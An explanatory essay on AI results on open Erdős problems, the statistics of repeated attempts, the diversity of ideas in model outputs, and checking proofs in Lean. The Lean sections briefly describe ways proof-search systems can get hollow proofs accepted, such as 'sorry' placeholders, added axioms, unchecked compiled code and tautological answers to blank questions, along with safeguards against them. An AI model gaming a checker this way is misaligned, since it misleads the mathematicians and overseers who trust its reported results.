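Erdős problems as a whole make a poor benchmark because their difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, according to Tao (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for this reason. A database of attempts in January 2026 showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*). For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI wanted a list fixed in advance, with a disclosed budget and no human help.

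Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. Two of them contain more than one conjecture, so his list has 68 conjectures. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult problems, and a solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He set no upper limit on difficulty, and the list includes the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. Bloom admits that the choice is personal and leans towards his own subjects.

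Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It could run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access. A separate program checked that the proof was valid and proved exactly the given statement. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

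OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the budget limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that came to $300 or less, which removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work using a tool that overstated how much money was left.

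The two also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
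| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each. All 172 of those attempts failed.

### What the successes and failures imply

No single hit rate describes Astra's results on this list. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which implies a hit rate of at least 61% with 95% confidence, and problem 126 in all four attempts, which implies at least 47%. These figures are rough because the budgets and set-ups differed, but the hit rate was well above zero on both problems, which had been open for decades.

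For most of the other conjectures, the only evidence is about three failed attempts each, which rules out very little. With a hit rate of one in three, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time, and even a hit rate of 60% would be just compatible with three failures.

The 172 failures are more informative when pooled. If someone had picked those 56 conjectures beforehand, the rule of three would put their average hit rate below about 1.7%. But they are the ones left after removing every conjecture Astra solved, so zero successes was guaranteed and the true upper limit is somewhat higher. The observed success rates average about 5% over all 61 conjectures that had repeated attempts, and problems 74 and 126 account for nearly two-thirds of that.

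Astra could probably solve a few of the 56. Problems 548 and 571 each had one success in three attempts. If their true hit rate is one in three, there should be one or two more conjectures like them on which every attempt happened to fail, or about six if the rate is one in ten. The results don't show which ones these are.

The evidence on cost is also mixed. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate roughly $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run, which they consider modest for an important open problem. That figure assumes every failed attempt stops at $300, but Astra's failures cost at least $545 each, so 65 of them come to more than $35,000. All attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. A strict $300 limit would have excluded three of the five, because every success on them cost more. The additional attempts were also allowed to run longer, so it is unclear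 whether the extra solutions came from trying again or from the longer runs.

Some features of the test make low scores likely. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument depends on known theorems that nobody has yet formalised. The disproof of Erdős's belief about equal distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but its formalisation took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom also chose only problems that were still open in August, which excluded the three to five Erdős problems of this calibre that, by his rough estimate, AI had already solved. The four older models' zeros therefore partly reflect how the problems were selected, since the list left out those that models of their generation had solved.

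The hit rate is much higher for easier problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that models resolved 30% of 492 conjectures about number sequences, most of them little studied, at $50 per attempt.

The solutions also cast doubt on guesses about how many difficult steps a proof needs. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. According to the conjecture, any graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points, where k is at most n.

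Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. For each possible order of the graph's n points, it counts the points that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. An inductive argument shows that if some tree on k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges contains every tree on k points. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It seems to depend on very few inspired choices, mainly what to count, yet people had failed to find it for over sixty years.

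Problem 126 could be solved in more than one way. It asks how many different primes must divide at least one sum of two members of a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved a lower bound proportional to log n, and Erdős later asked for any bound that grows faster. Astra's four proofs contained three distinct arguments, all elementary and fairly short, with bounds proportional to n<sup>1/8</sup>, n<sup>1/3</sup> and n<sup>1/2</sup>. Any one of these was enough, which probably helps to explain why all four attempts succeeded. On Bloom's first reading, the six disproofs of problem 74 also contained three distinct arguments.

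But Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and he expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it. The problem concerns how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph.

### The disproof of problem 1

Problem 1 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he later called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest of n different positive whole numbers can be if every possible selection of them, including the empty one, has a different total.

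Powers of two satisfy the condition. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each total from 0 to 15 exactly once. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also satisfy it, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. If N is the largest of n numbers that satisfy the condition, their 2<sup>n</sup> selections all have different totals between 0 and n times N, so N must be at least roughly 2<sup>n</sup>/n. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this lower bound to a constant times 2<sup>n</sup>/√n. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>.

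With powers of two, N is half of 2<sup>n</sup>, and with 3, 5, 6 and 7 it is seven-sixteenths. The best earlier construction, by Tom Bohman, brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Its proof constructs larger and larger square tables of fractions, called matrices. Their determinants, each a single number calculated from a matrix, shrink towards zero. Other properties of the matrices allowed Astra to turn them into sets with the required distinct totals. The proof doesn't establish how large n must be for a given fraction, though Bloom thinks that a little more work could supply this. While trying to understand the proof, he rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

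This problem also shows the limits of checking steps one at a time. A program can easily compute the fraction for any proposed set, so one could search for sets with lower and lower fractions. But no finite list of such sets would have settled the question, because Erdős's conjecture allowed the fixed fraction to be as small as necessary. A disproof required a method that works for arbitrarily large n.

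Two of Astra's four attempts succeeded, one after 27 hours and the other after 84, apparently with the same basic argument. With so few attempts, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even 7% would be high for a question that had been open for 95 years.

### New models and extra attempts

The four other models each attempted problems 74 and 126 once, and all eight attempts failed. That would have been unlikely if their average hit rate on the two problems had been above about 31%. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts. Yet the models are close together on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. A model with a modest lead in general ability can evidently have a large lead on particular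 problems, as would be expected if the chances of success at each step multiply.

More of the 68 conjectures have been solved since September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 as solved by October 29, by AI or people and under any budget. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs, which thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, attributes to a single unreleased model working mostly from one prompt. By comparison, Astra's repeated attempts had solved three conjectures beyond the two in the official benchmark count. The comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI's runs didn't follow the benchmark's rules, but the increase is hard to explain without a better model.

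The same thing happened earlier on FrontierMath problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems from Tier 4, the hardest level, in each of two runs. The two runs together solved eight, so the second raised the share solved from 13% to 17%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. In 2025 Epoch AI had judged that about 20% of all FrontierMath problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. That may well have been right about those models, but it soon stopped being a useful guide to what AI could solve.

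A "near-zero" hit rate therefore describes only one model on one problem at a particular date. If a model has failed on a conjecture a hundred times, a mathematician with $300 to spend would probably do better to try the next model once than to try the old one again. Extra attempts help most when the hit rate is between a few percent and a half, as it probably was for Astra on problems 548 and 571. With only one attempt at each, Astra would more likely than not have solved neither.

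## Whether many outputs contain many different ideas

A proof either works or fails, but most ideas vary in quality by degrees, and people who generate many usually want only the best one. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that most organisations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones. In their account, the quality of the idea a group ends up with depends on how many ideas it generates, how good they are on average, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can identify the best ones.

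### The best of many

If each idea is an independent random draw, it is easy to calculate how the quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which about two-thirds of ideas lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best of ten ideas then lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

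Height illustrates these numbers. Among men with an average height of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of ten would be about 186 cm, the tallest of 1,000 about 198 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. Going from 1,000 men to a million therefore adds about 11 cm, the same as the difference between the average man and the tallest of ten.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, improving the model is usually more efficient than generating more ideas with it. If one model's average idea is a standard deviation better than another's, its best idea in 1,000 is as good as the other's best in about 50,000. Spread matters even more. If two models have the same average but one has 50% more spread, its best idea in 1,000 is as good as the other's best in a million.

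Generating many ideas helps far more if their quality has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good ideas are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. Suppose ideas ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare. Generating a hundred times as many ideas then typically makes the best one ten times as valuable, regardless of the starting number. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of ideas | Best idea on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average | Typical best idea with this heavy tail, in multiples of the average value |
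|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 600 |

The two distributions also differ in how much better ideas raise the hit rate. If an ambitious result needs an idea six standard deviations above a model's average, about one idea in a billion qualifies under a bell curve. Raising the average by one standard deviation makes such ideas about 290 times as common. With the heavy tail, doubling the value of every idea makes ideas above any high bar only four times as common, and making four times as many attempts would yield just as many of them.

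It is hard to say which curve describes research ideas. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton argues for a long, thin upper tail. His creativity formula multiplies its factors, so one low factor makes the score low. If he added them, the scores would look more like a bell curve, with middling ideas the most common. The argument explains well why good ideas are rare. But the score can't exceed 1, so generating more ideas can't greatly improve on one that already scores close to 1. An idea's value to the world may have no such limit, but a few hundred rated ideas can't show how valuable a one-in-a-million idea would be. The same difficulty arises with hit rates near zero.

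Girotra and colleagues also ran an experiment, which their June 2009 draft describes in detail. They had 44 product-design students at the University of Pennsylvania invent sports products or products for student rooms. Each student worked once in a team of four for 30 minutes and once in a hybrid arrangement, with ten minutes alone followed by twenty in a group of four. The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' commercial value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea, and 88 other students said how likely they would be to buy the products.

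The hybrid groups produced about three times as many ideas as the teams in the same time. Their ideas were also slightly better on average, by 0.25 points for commercial value and 0.35 for likelihood of purchase, and the scores varied about as much on both sides. The hybrid groups' lead was larger when only each side's five best ideas were compared, as the theory predicts when one side has more ideas. But when the groups chose their own top five, much of that advantage disappeared, and for commercial value the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the panel's was below 0.2 at best.

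Building on other people's ideas didn't help either. Ideas that resembled the one just before were worse on average, which supports letting people work separately at first. But four runs of one model on the same prompt all start from the same background, unlike four students working alone.

### Whether people with more ideas have better ones

The best-known form of the volume argument comes from Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming: "It is almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation." Osborn also expected the second half of a session to produce more good ideas than the first, because early ideas are unlikely to be the best. *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation* (Reinig and Briggs, 2008) reviews decades of research on his rule. Many studies only counted ideas and assumed that more ideas would include more good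 ones. Of those that measured quality, some found that it rose with quantity and others found no relationship.

*Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports one of the most favourable results, a correlation of 0.893 between quantity and quality across 69 groups of three to eight people. How impressive that is depends on which kind of quality is measured. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* distinguishes the total quality of everything a person produces from the average quality per product. The total normally rises with the number of ideas, even if each new idea is no better than the last or somewhat worse. A high correlation with the total is therefore weak evidence that another hundred ideas would be worth having.

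Reinig and Briggs tested this more directly by tracking the order in which ideas arrived. They gave 14 groups of five students 40 minutes to propose solutions to the problems of an overcrowded business school. Everyone typed anonymously and at the same time, so nobody had to wait for a turn. Two experts scored each idea from 1 to 4. The average group proposed 38 ideas, of which 24 got the lowest score and two or three got the highest.

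Good ideas became rarer as the sessions went on. For ideas with the highest score, a curve that rises with the square root of the number of ideas explained about 95% of the variation, against 87% for a straight line. On such a curve, a group needs four times as many ideas to get twice as many good ones. The exact shape is uncertain because each group had so few top ideas. When Reinig and Briggs also counted ideas that scored 2 as good, the curve's advantage over a straight line was not statistically significant. But their data showed nothing like the accelerating returns that Osborn expected.

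They suggest that people get stuck in one line of thought, so later ideas resemble earlier ones, and that some problems have only a limited number of good solutions. Either cause would take time to have a visible effect, which could explain why earlier studies, many with sessions of 15 minutes or less, had different results.

Simonton's equal-odds rule also implies that a composer's proportion of masterpieces shouldn't improve with experience over a career. Simonton had found no such improvement in ten classical composers. Kozbelt's *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers* (2004) repeated the analysis with 18 composers and 6,560 works, weighting each work by its performance time. The proportion of masterpiece-level music rose with age for most of the composers and fell for none. Kozbelt concludes that composers probably get better at judging and developing their ideas, which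 the rule doesn't allow for.

The rule also fails in the opposite direction to diminishing returns, when people with more ideas have better ones on average. In *Not Quite Equal Odds* (Friis-Olivarius and Christensen, 2019), 154 students listed unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a towel. Equal odds predicts no relationship between the number of ideas and their average quality, but the two had a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was strongest among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait, and absent among those who scored low. However, the study compared different people, and those who listed more uses may have been more creative. Making another student list twice as many might not improve that student's average.

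Some of the disagreement comes from tests that are too loose. *Strict Equal Odds*, by Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, proposes a test that compares the variation in people's hit counts with the variation expected by chance if everyone had the same hit rate. The test can also show whether some people have higher hit rates than others, a difference that a strong correlation between output and hits can easily hide.

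None of these findings carries over directly to samples from one model. Separate runs on one prompt satisfy the equal-odds rule automatically, because the thousandth run has the same chance of producing a good output as the first. Fatigue, getting stuck and learning don't affect later runs, so the improvement with age that Kozbelt found can't occur unless the prompt or the model changes. But a person who has just suggested using a brick as a doorstop will usually avoid suggesting it again, while a fresh run has no record of the ideas other runs produced, so it can repeat them. The number of good outputs therefore grows in proportion to the number of runs, but the number of different good ideas may hardly grow.

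### How repetition limits a search

Suppose a model has 101 possible ideas for a problem. It produces one of them 90% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. The formula for repeated attempts gives each idea's chance of appearing at least once, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of different ideas. That number is about two for ten runs, ten for 100 runs, and 64 for 1,000 runs. If all 101 ideas were equally likely, 100 runs would be enough to produce about 64, so the model needs about ten times as many runs because it repeats one idea so often.

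Variety also affects how far a mathematician's chance of a proof can rise with repeated runs. Suppose there are ten approaches to her conjecture, only one can work, and a run using it succeeds one time in twenty. One model picks one of the ten at random on every run. Another always takes the same approach, which, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each model has a 0.5% chance of a proof on a single run, so a test with one attempt can't distinguish them. After 60 runs, the chance of at least one proof is 26% with the varied model and 9.5% with the repetitive one. With more runs, the varied model's chance approaches 100%, while the repetitive model's never exceeds 10%.

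Repeating an approach can be worthwhile. In this example even the right approach usually fails, and a model that dropped it after one failure would probably miss the proof. But repetition is more wasteful on open problems than on exam questions. The most obvious approach to an exam question is often right, whereas specialists have usually already tried the obvious approaches to a well-known conjecture. A model that spends 90% of its runs on those approaches may be using only the other 10% productively.

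### How often models repeat themselves

For an early study of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Experts wrote research ideas, a system built on a language model generated others, and reviewers rated both without knowing the source. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. Such ratings can't show whether an idea works, which takes an experiment.

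The system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them, or 5%, were not near-duplicates of others. If quality follows a bell curve and the 200 are like random draws, the best of them is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 4,000 different ideas would be about 3.6 above it. With the heavy tail from the table, the best of 200 would typically be worth less than a quarter of the best of 4,000. Repeats also become more common as the collection grows, so another 4,000 outputs from the same system would probably add fewer than 200 new ideas.

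A year later, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that repetition extends across models. They used an embedding model to compare answers to open-ended requests. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests typically have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

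In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Sometimes two models gave exactly the same answer. To measure the overlap, they took the 50 most similar answers to a request and counted how many models had produced them. The count would be one if every model had its own separate set of answers, but it was about eight.

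Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged how Jiang's group interpreted these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). Some of them had also explained the power laws in repeated sampling. They first objected to the comparison with unrelated requests, because two answers about time share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. So a similarity of 0.8 can't show that two answers contain the same idea.

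Some repetition remains even with this fairer comparison. In one test by Jiang's group, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count of eight models would be about 22 if it were impossible to tell from an answer which model wrote it, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

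They then avoided similarity scores by using a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of the 2,150 answers that Jiang's group had collected from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving made up only 3.3%. The claim of two clusters was therefore wrong, and the models look even more repetitive than it suggested. One model had answered with long lists of metaphors. The other 42 gave 78 different comparisons in 2,100 answers, or fewer than four per hundred answers. That is close to the 5% that Si's group found for research ideas, although the two studies counted differently.

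Schaeffer's group collected a newer set of 750 answers from 15 models, and 80.5% of them used a river metaphor. Among the answers with a single metaphor, the share was 85%. The effective number of ideas is a useful summary of this variety, calculated as e raised to the entropy of the ideas' shares. Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of ten, while the example above with 101 ideas gives about 2.2 because one idea dominates. For the answers with a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

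Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's group tried. On average across those topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that could be classified. It is unclear how people's answers would compare, since people have long described time as a river too. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

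This evidence is only suggestive for research problems. A model asked for one metaphor has no reason to avoid the conventional answer, whereas a model working on a proof for hours can notice that an approach has failed and try another. Astra's repeated proofs of Erdős problem 126, for example, didn't all use the same argument. But those were all successes on one problem, and the failed attempts on other problems could have been much more alike.

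### What it takes to get more variety

Methods for increasing variety usually lower average quality, because a model's most likely answer is often better than the alternatives. Suppose a method widens the spread of quality by 20% but lowers the average by half a standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas falls from 1.5 to about 1.3 standard deviations above the original average, while the best of 1,000 rises from 3.2 to 3.4 and the best of a million from 4.9 to 5.3. The method therefore helps only someone who will read more than about 100 ideas.

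#### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to make outputs more varied is to raise the temperature at which the software draws tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%, which makes the rarest token about seven times as likely.

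Temperature applies to every token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose a solution has 50 such tokens and the model gets each right 99% of the time at temperature 1. It then gets all 50 right about 61% of the time, but less than 1% of the time at temperature 2. Smaller increases cause fewer errors but also add less variety. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature recovered only part of the coverage lost in reinforcement learning.

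Some sampling rules are designed to avoid this problem. One, called min-p, discards every token whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely one, so it allows variation mainly where the model has several plausible choices. The 61% of pairs above 0.8 in the study by Jiang's group came from a test with min-p, which reduced the most extreme repetition only slightly. The group concluded that fixing the problem requires changes in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling rule's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They also cite a reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. It found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

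#### Asking for something different

Researchers can also ask for variety directly in the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics, collecting 50 answers per combination. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something else.

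All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. For the poet prompt, the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts differ, rose by 66% within a single model and by 175% across all 15 models together. The gain in ideas was much smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that couldn't be classified also doubled, from 20% to about 40%, so the true change in ideas could be higher or lower than measured. The study didn't measure whether the metaphors got better or worse.

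A mathematician often knows which approaches have failed, so she can give the model a more specific instruction to avoid them. In the example where the model produces one idea 90% of the time and each of a hundred others 0.1% of the time, ruling out the common idea makes each of the others ten times as likely. If one of those is right and the model can carry it out reliably, she needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success instead of about 3,000. But if the common idea was right and earlier attempts had carried it out badly, the instruction rules out the only idea that would have worked.

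#### Choosing a plan first

Different outputs can contain the same idea. Two programs may have different variable names and layouts but use the same wrong algorithm. *PlanSearch*, the method introduced in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), is meant to create variety before the model writes any code. The model first writes observations about the problem in ordinary language, then uses them to build different plans, and finally turns the plans into programs. A short list of observations can lead to many plans, since ten observations form 45 pairs.

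The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems designed to exclude any that the models had seen in training. With PlanSearch, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded on 77.0% of the problems, compared with at best 60.6% for 200 ordinary attempts and 41.4% for a single attempt. In the study, the variety of ideas a model generated also accurately predicted how much it would gain from searching.

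This is better evidence than the metaphors, because the extra variety led to more solved problems. But 200 attempts with PlanSearch also include writing observations and plans, so equal numbers of attempts don't take equal amounts of computation. The average program may also have got worse without affecting coverage. For a proof, the method would have to generate the right plan and then complete it, and testing a plan for a hard conjecture may take much more work than testing one for a short program.

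#### Using several models

The other way to get variety is to use models that differ from one another. Suppose that each of two models has a 10% chance per attempt of solving any problem in one half of a set, and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts per problem with one model solve 44% of the set on average. If the two models can solve opposite halves, ten attempts per problem with each solve 65%. If they can solve only the same half, splitting the attempts gains nothing. The overlap that Jiang's group found between models therefore matters more here than the repetition within each model.

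The FrontierMath results suggest that variety can help, since all available models together had solved more problems than GPT-5 did in 32 runs. Variety does not account for all of the difference, because the combined models also made many more attempts and included a system with web search.

Dividing attempts among several models leaves fewer for the strongest one. Only Astra solved Erdős problems 74 and 126, so a mathematician who had divided a small budget equally among the five models would have spent four-fifths of it on models that solved neither problem.

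## Checking ideas by machine

A model that produces thousands of different ideas is of little use if nobody can find the good ones. Suppose it writes 10,000 candidate proofs of a conjecture, exactly one of which is correct, and a reviewer, human or machine, accepts 90% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones. The reviewer will probably accept the correct proof, but will also accept about 200 wrong ones. An accepted proof has less than a one in 200 chance of being correct, and reading all the accepted proofs at a rate of one per working day would take most of a year.

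Generating more candidates doesn't improve these odds. A million candidates at the same hit rate would contain about 100 correct proofs, and the reviewer would accept about 20,000 wrong ones. For half of the accepted proofs to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.009%. The table shows the share of accepted candidates that are correct at different hit rates and false positive rates, for a reviewer who accepts 90% of correct candidates.

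| Hit rate | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 92% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

A reviewer that is good enough for everyday mathematics can therefore be useless for a long search. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two researchers who used ChatGPT to prove a result about a well-known optimisation method and estimated that about 80% of its arguments were wrong. If one argument in five is correct, and a reviewer has a 2% false positive rate, about 92% of the arguments it accepted would be correct. A better model therefore produces more correct arguments and also makes each acceptance more trustworthy.

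Reviewing every candidate several times also helps if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If three reviewers had to agree, fewer than one wrong proof in 10,000 would pass, and about 90% of accepted proofs would be correct. But some wrong proofs are more convincing than others. If a tenth of the 200 errors would fool any reviewer of this kind, about 20 wrong proofs would pass any number of reviews.

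### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean comes closest to the low false positive rate that a long search needs. Its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, usually takes far less computation to run than the proof took to produce. Nobody has to read the failures, so a mathematician loses no time if a model generates a million wrong proofs before a right one.

A file that Lean compiles may still not prove the intended theorem. It can contain the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step, or it can change the assumptions or add an axiom. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that guards against this. The system keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a separate program accepts it or the budget runs out. That program compares the submission with a locked copy of the original statement, rejects any axiom outside a short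 permitted list, and has Lean's kernel check the proof again. When Moalla and colleagues applied a similarly strict standard to another system's accepted proofs, they had to discard 35 proofs from nine runs because those proofs relied on the output of ordinary compiled code, which the kernel doesn't check.

Small loopholes matter more as the number of attempts grows. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a way to get a wrong proof accepted, someone who makes ten attempts will almost certainly never notice. But if only one attempt in a million produces a real proof, there would be ten false proofs for each real one. Epoch AI says Lean itself surely contains bugs too, but expects false positives to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise.

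Lean's larger drawback is that it rejects correct mathematics that nobody has managed to formalise. The formal disproof of Erdős's belief about equal distances grew to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's standard library, and the formal version had to prove it from first principles. By comparison, h1's longest accepted proof had 7,124 lines. Checking can also take too long. All sixteen of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended when Lean repeatedly timed out.

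If a model can formalise only one in twenty of its correct proofs within the budget, it needs twenty times as many attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider rejected correct solutions less of a problem than false acceptances, because one can generate more solutions until a correct one passes. They add that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but aren't sure whether this happens in practice. It seems a real possibility for conjectures in fields that Lean's libraries barely cover. If every manageable proof depends on a theory that would take a million lines to formalise, more attempts at the same budget are unlikely to help.

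### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by it. Moalla's group ran h1 on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures, a Google project that collects unsolved conjectures written in Lean. h1 settled eight of them. It also produced short disproofs of several formal statements that turned out to be faulty translations of famous or respectable conjectures.

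One was a version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture says that a smooth four-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same overall shape as one, in a loose sense that allows stretching and squashing. Mathematicians take for granted that the space is Hausdorff, which means that any two of its points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Lean statement left this condition out. A simple one-dimensional example of a non-Hausdorff space is a line with two separate points at zero, where every neighbourhood of one overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. Four-dimensional non-Hausdorff spaces can have the right overall shape without being spheres, so the Lean statement was false, though the conjecture itself remains open.

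Other mistakes were just as easy to overlook:

- A statement based on an Erdős problem about triangles allowed negative areas and repeated corners.
- Another asked for one number that would work for every N, although the quantity in question depends on N.
- Two statements about graphs counted edges where the original problems counted points.

Some files also left the answer to a question blank for the prover to fill in. When asked for the largest possible value of a quantity, a system could then answer "the largest possible value of that quantity" and prove that the two are equal. Moalla and colleagues don't count such answers as solutions. Of the eight statements that h1 settled, they had to repair two before h1 could prove them.

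Faulty statements are a particular danger in a long list of problems, because they are often much easier to settle than the real problems. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 formal statements are faulty, and a system settles all 20 of them along with 3% of the sound ones. It will report about 49 solutions, of which 20 are worthless, even if the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

For a named target the remedy takes little work, because one careful reading of the statement by an expert covers every attempt at it, however many there are. The 68 conjectures on which Astra was tested are an intermediate case. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the statements, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review at Epoch AI, which says its reviewers aren't Lean experts and is looking for more expert review.

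### Programs that test an object

Some open problems need no formal proof because their solution is an object that an ordinary program can test. One example is the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table with 668 rows and columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. To test a proposed table, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Finding the table by blind search is hopeless, because the number of ways to fill it in has more than 134,000 digits.

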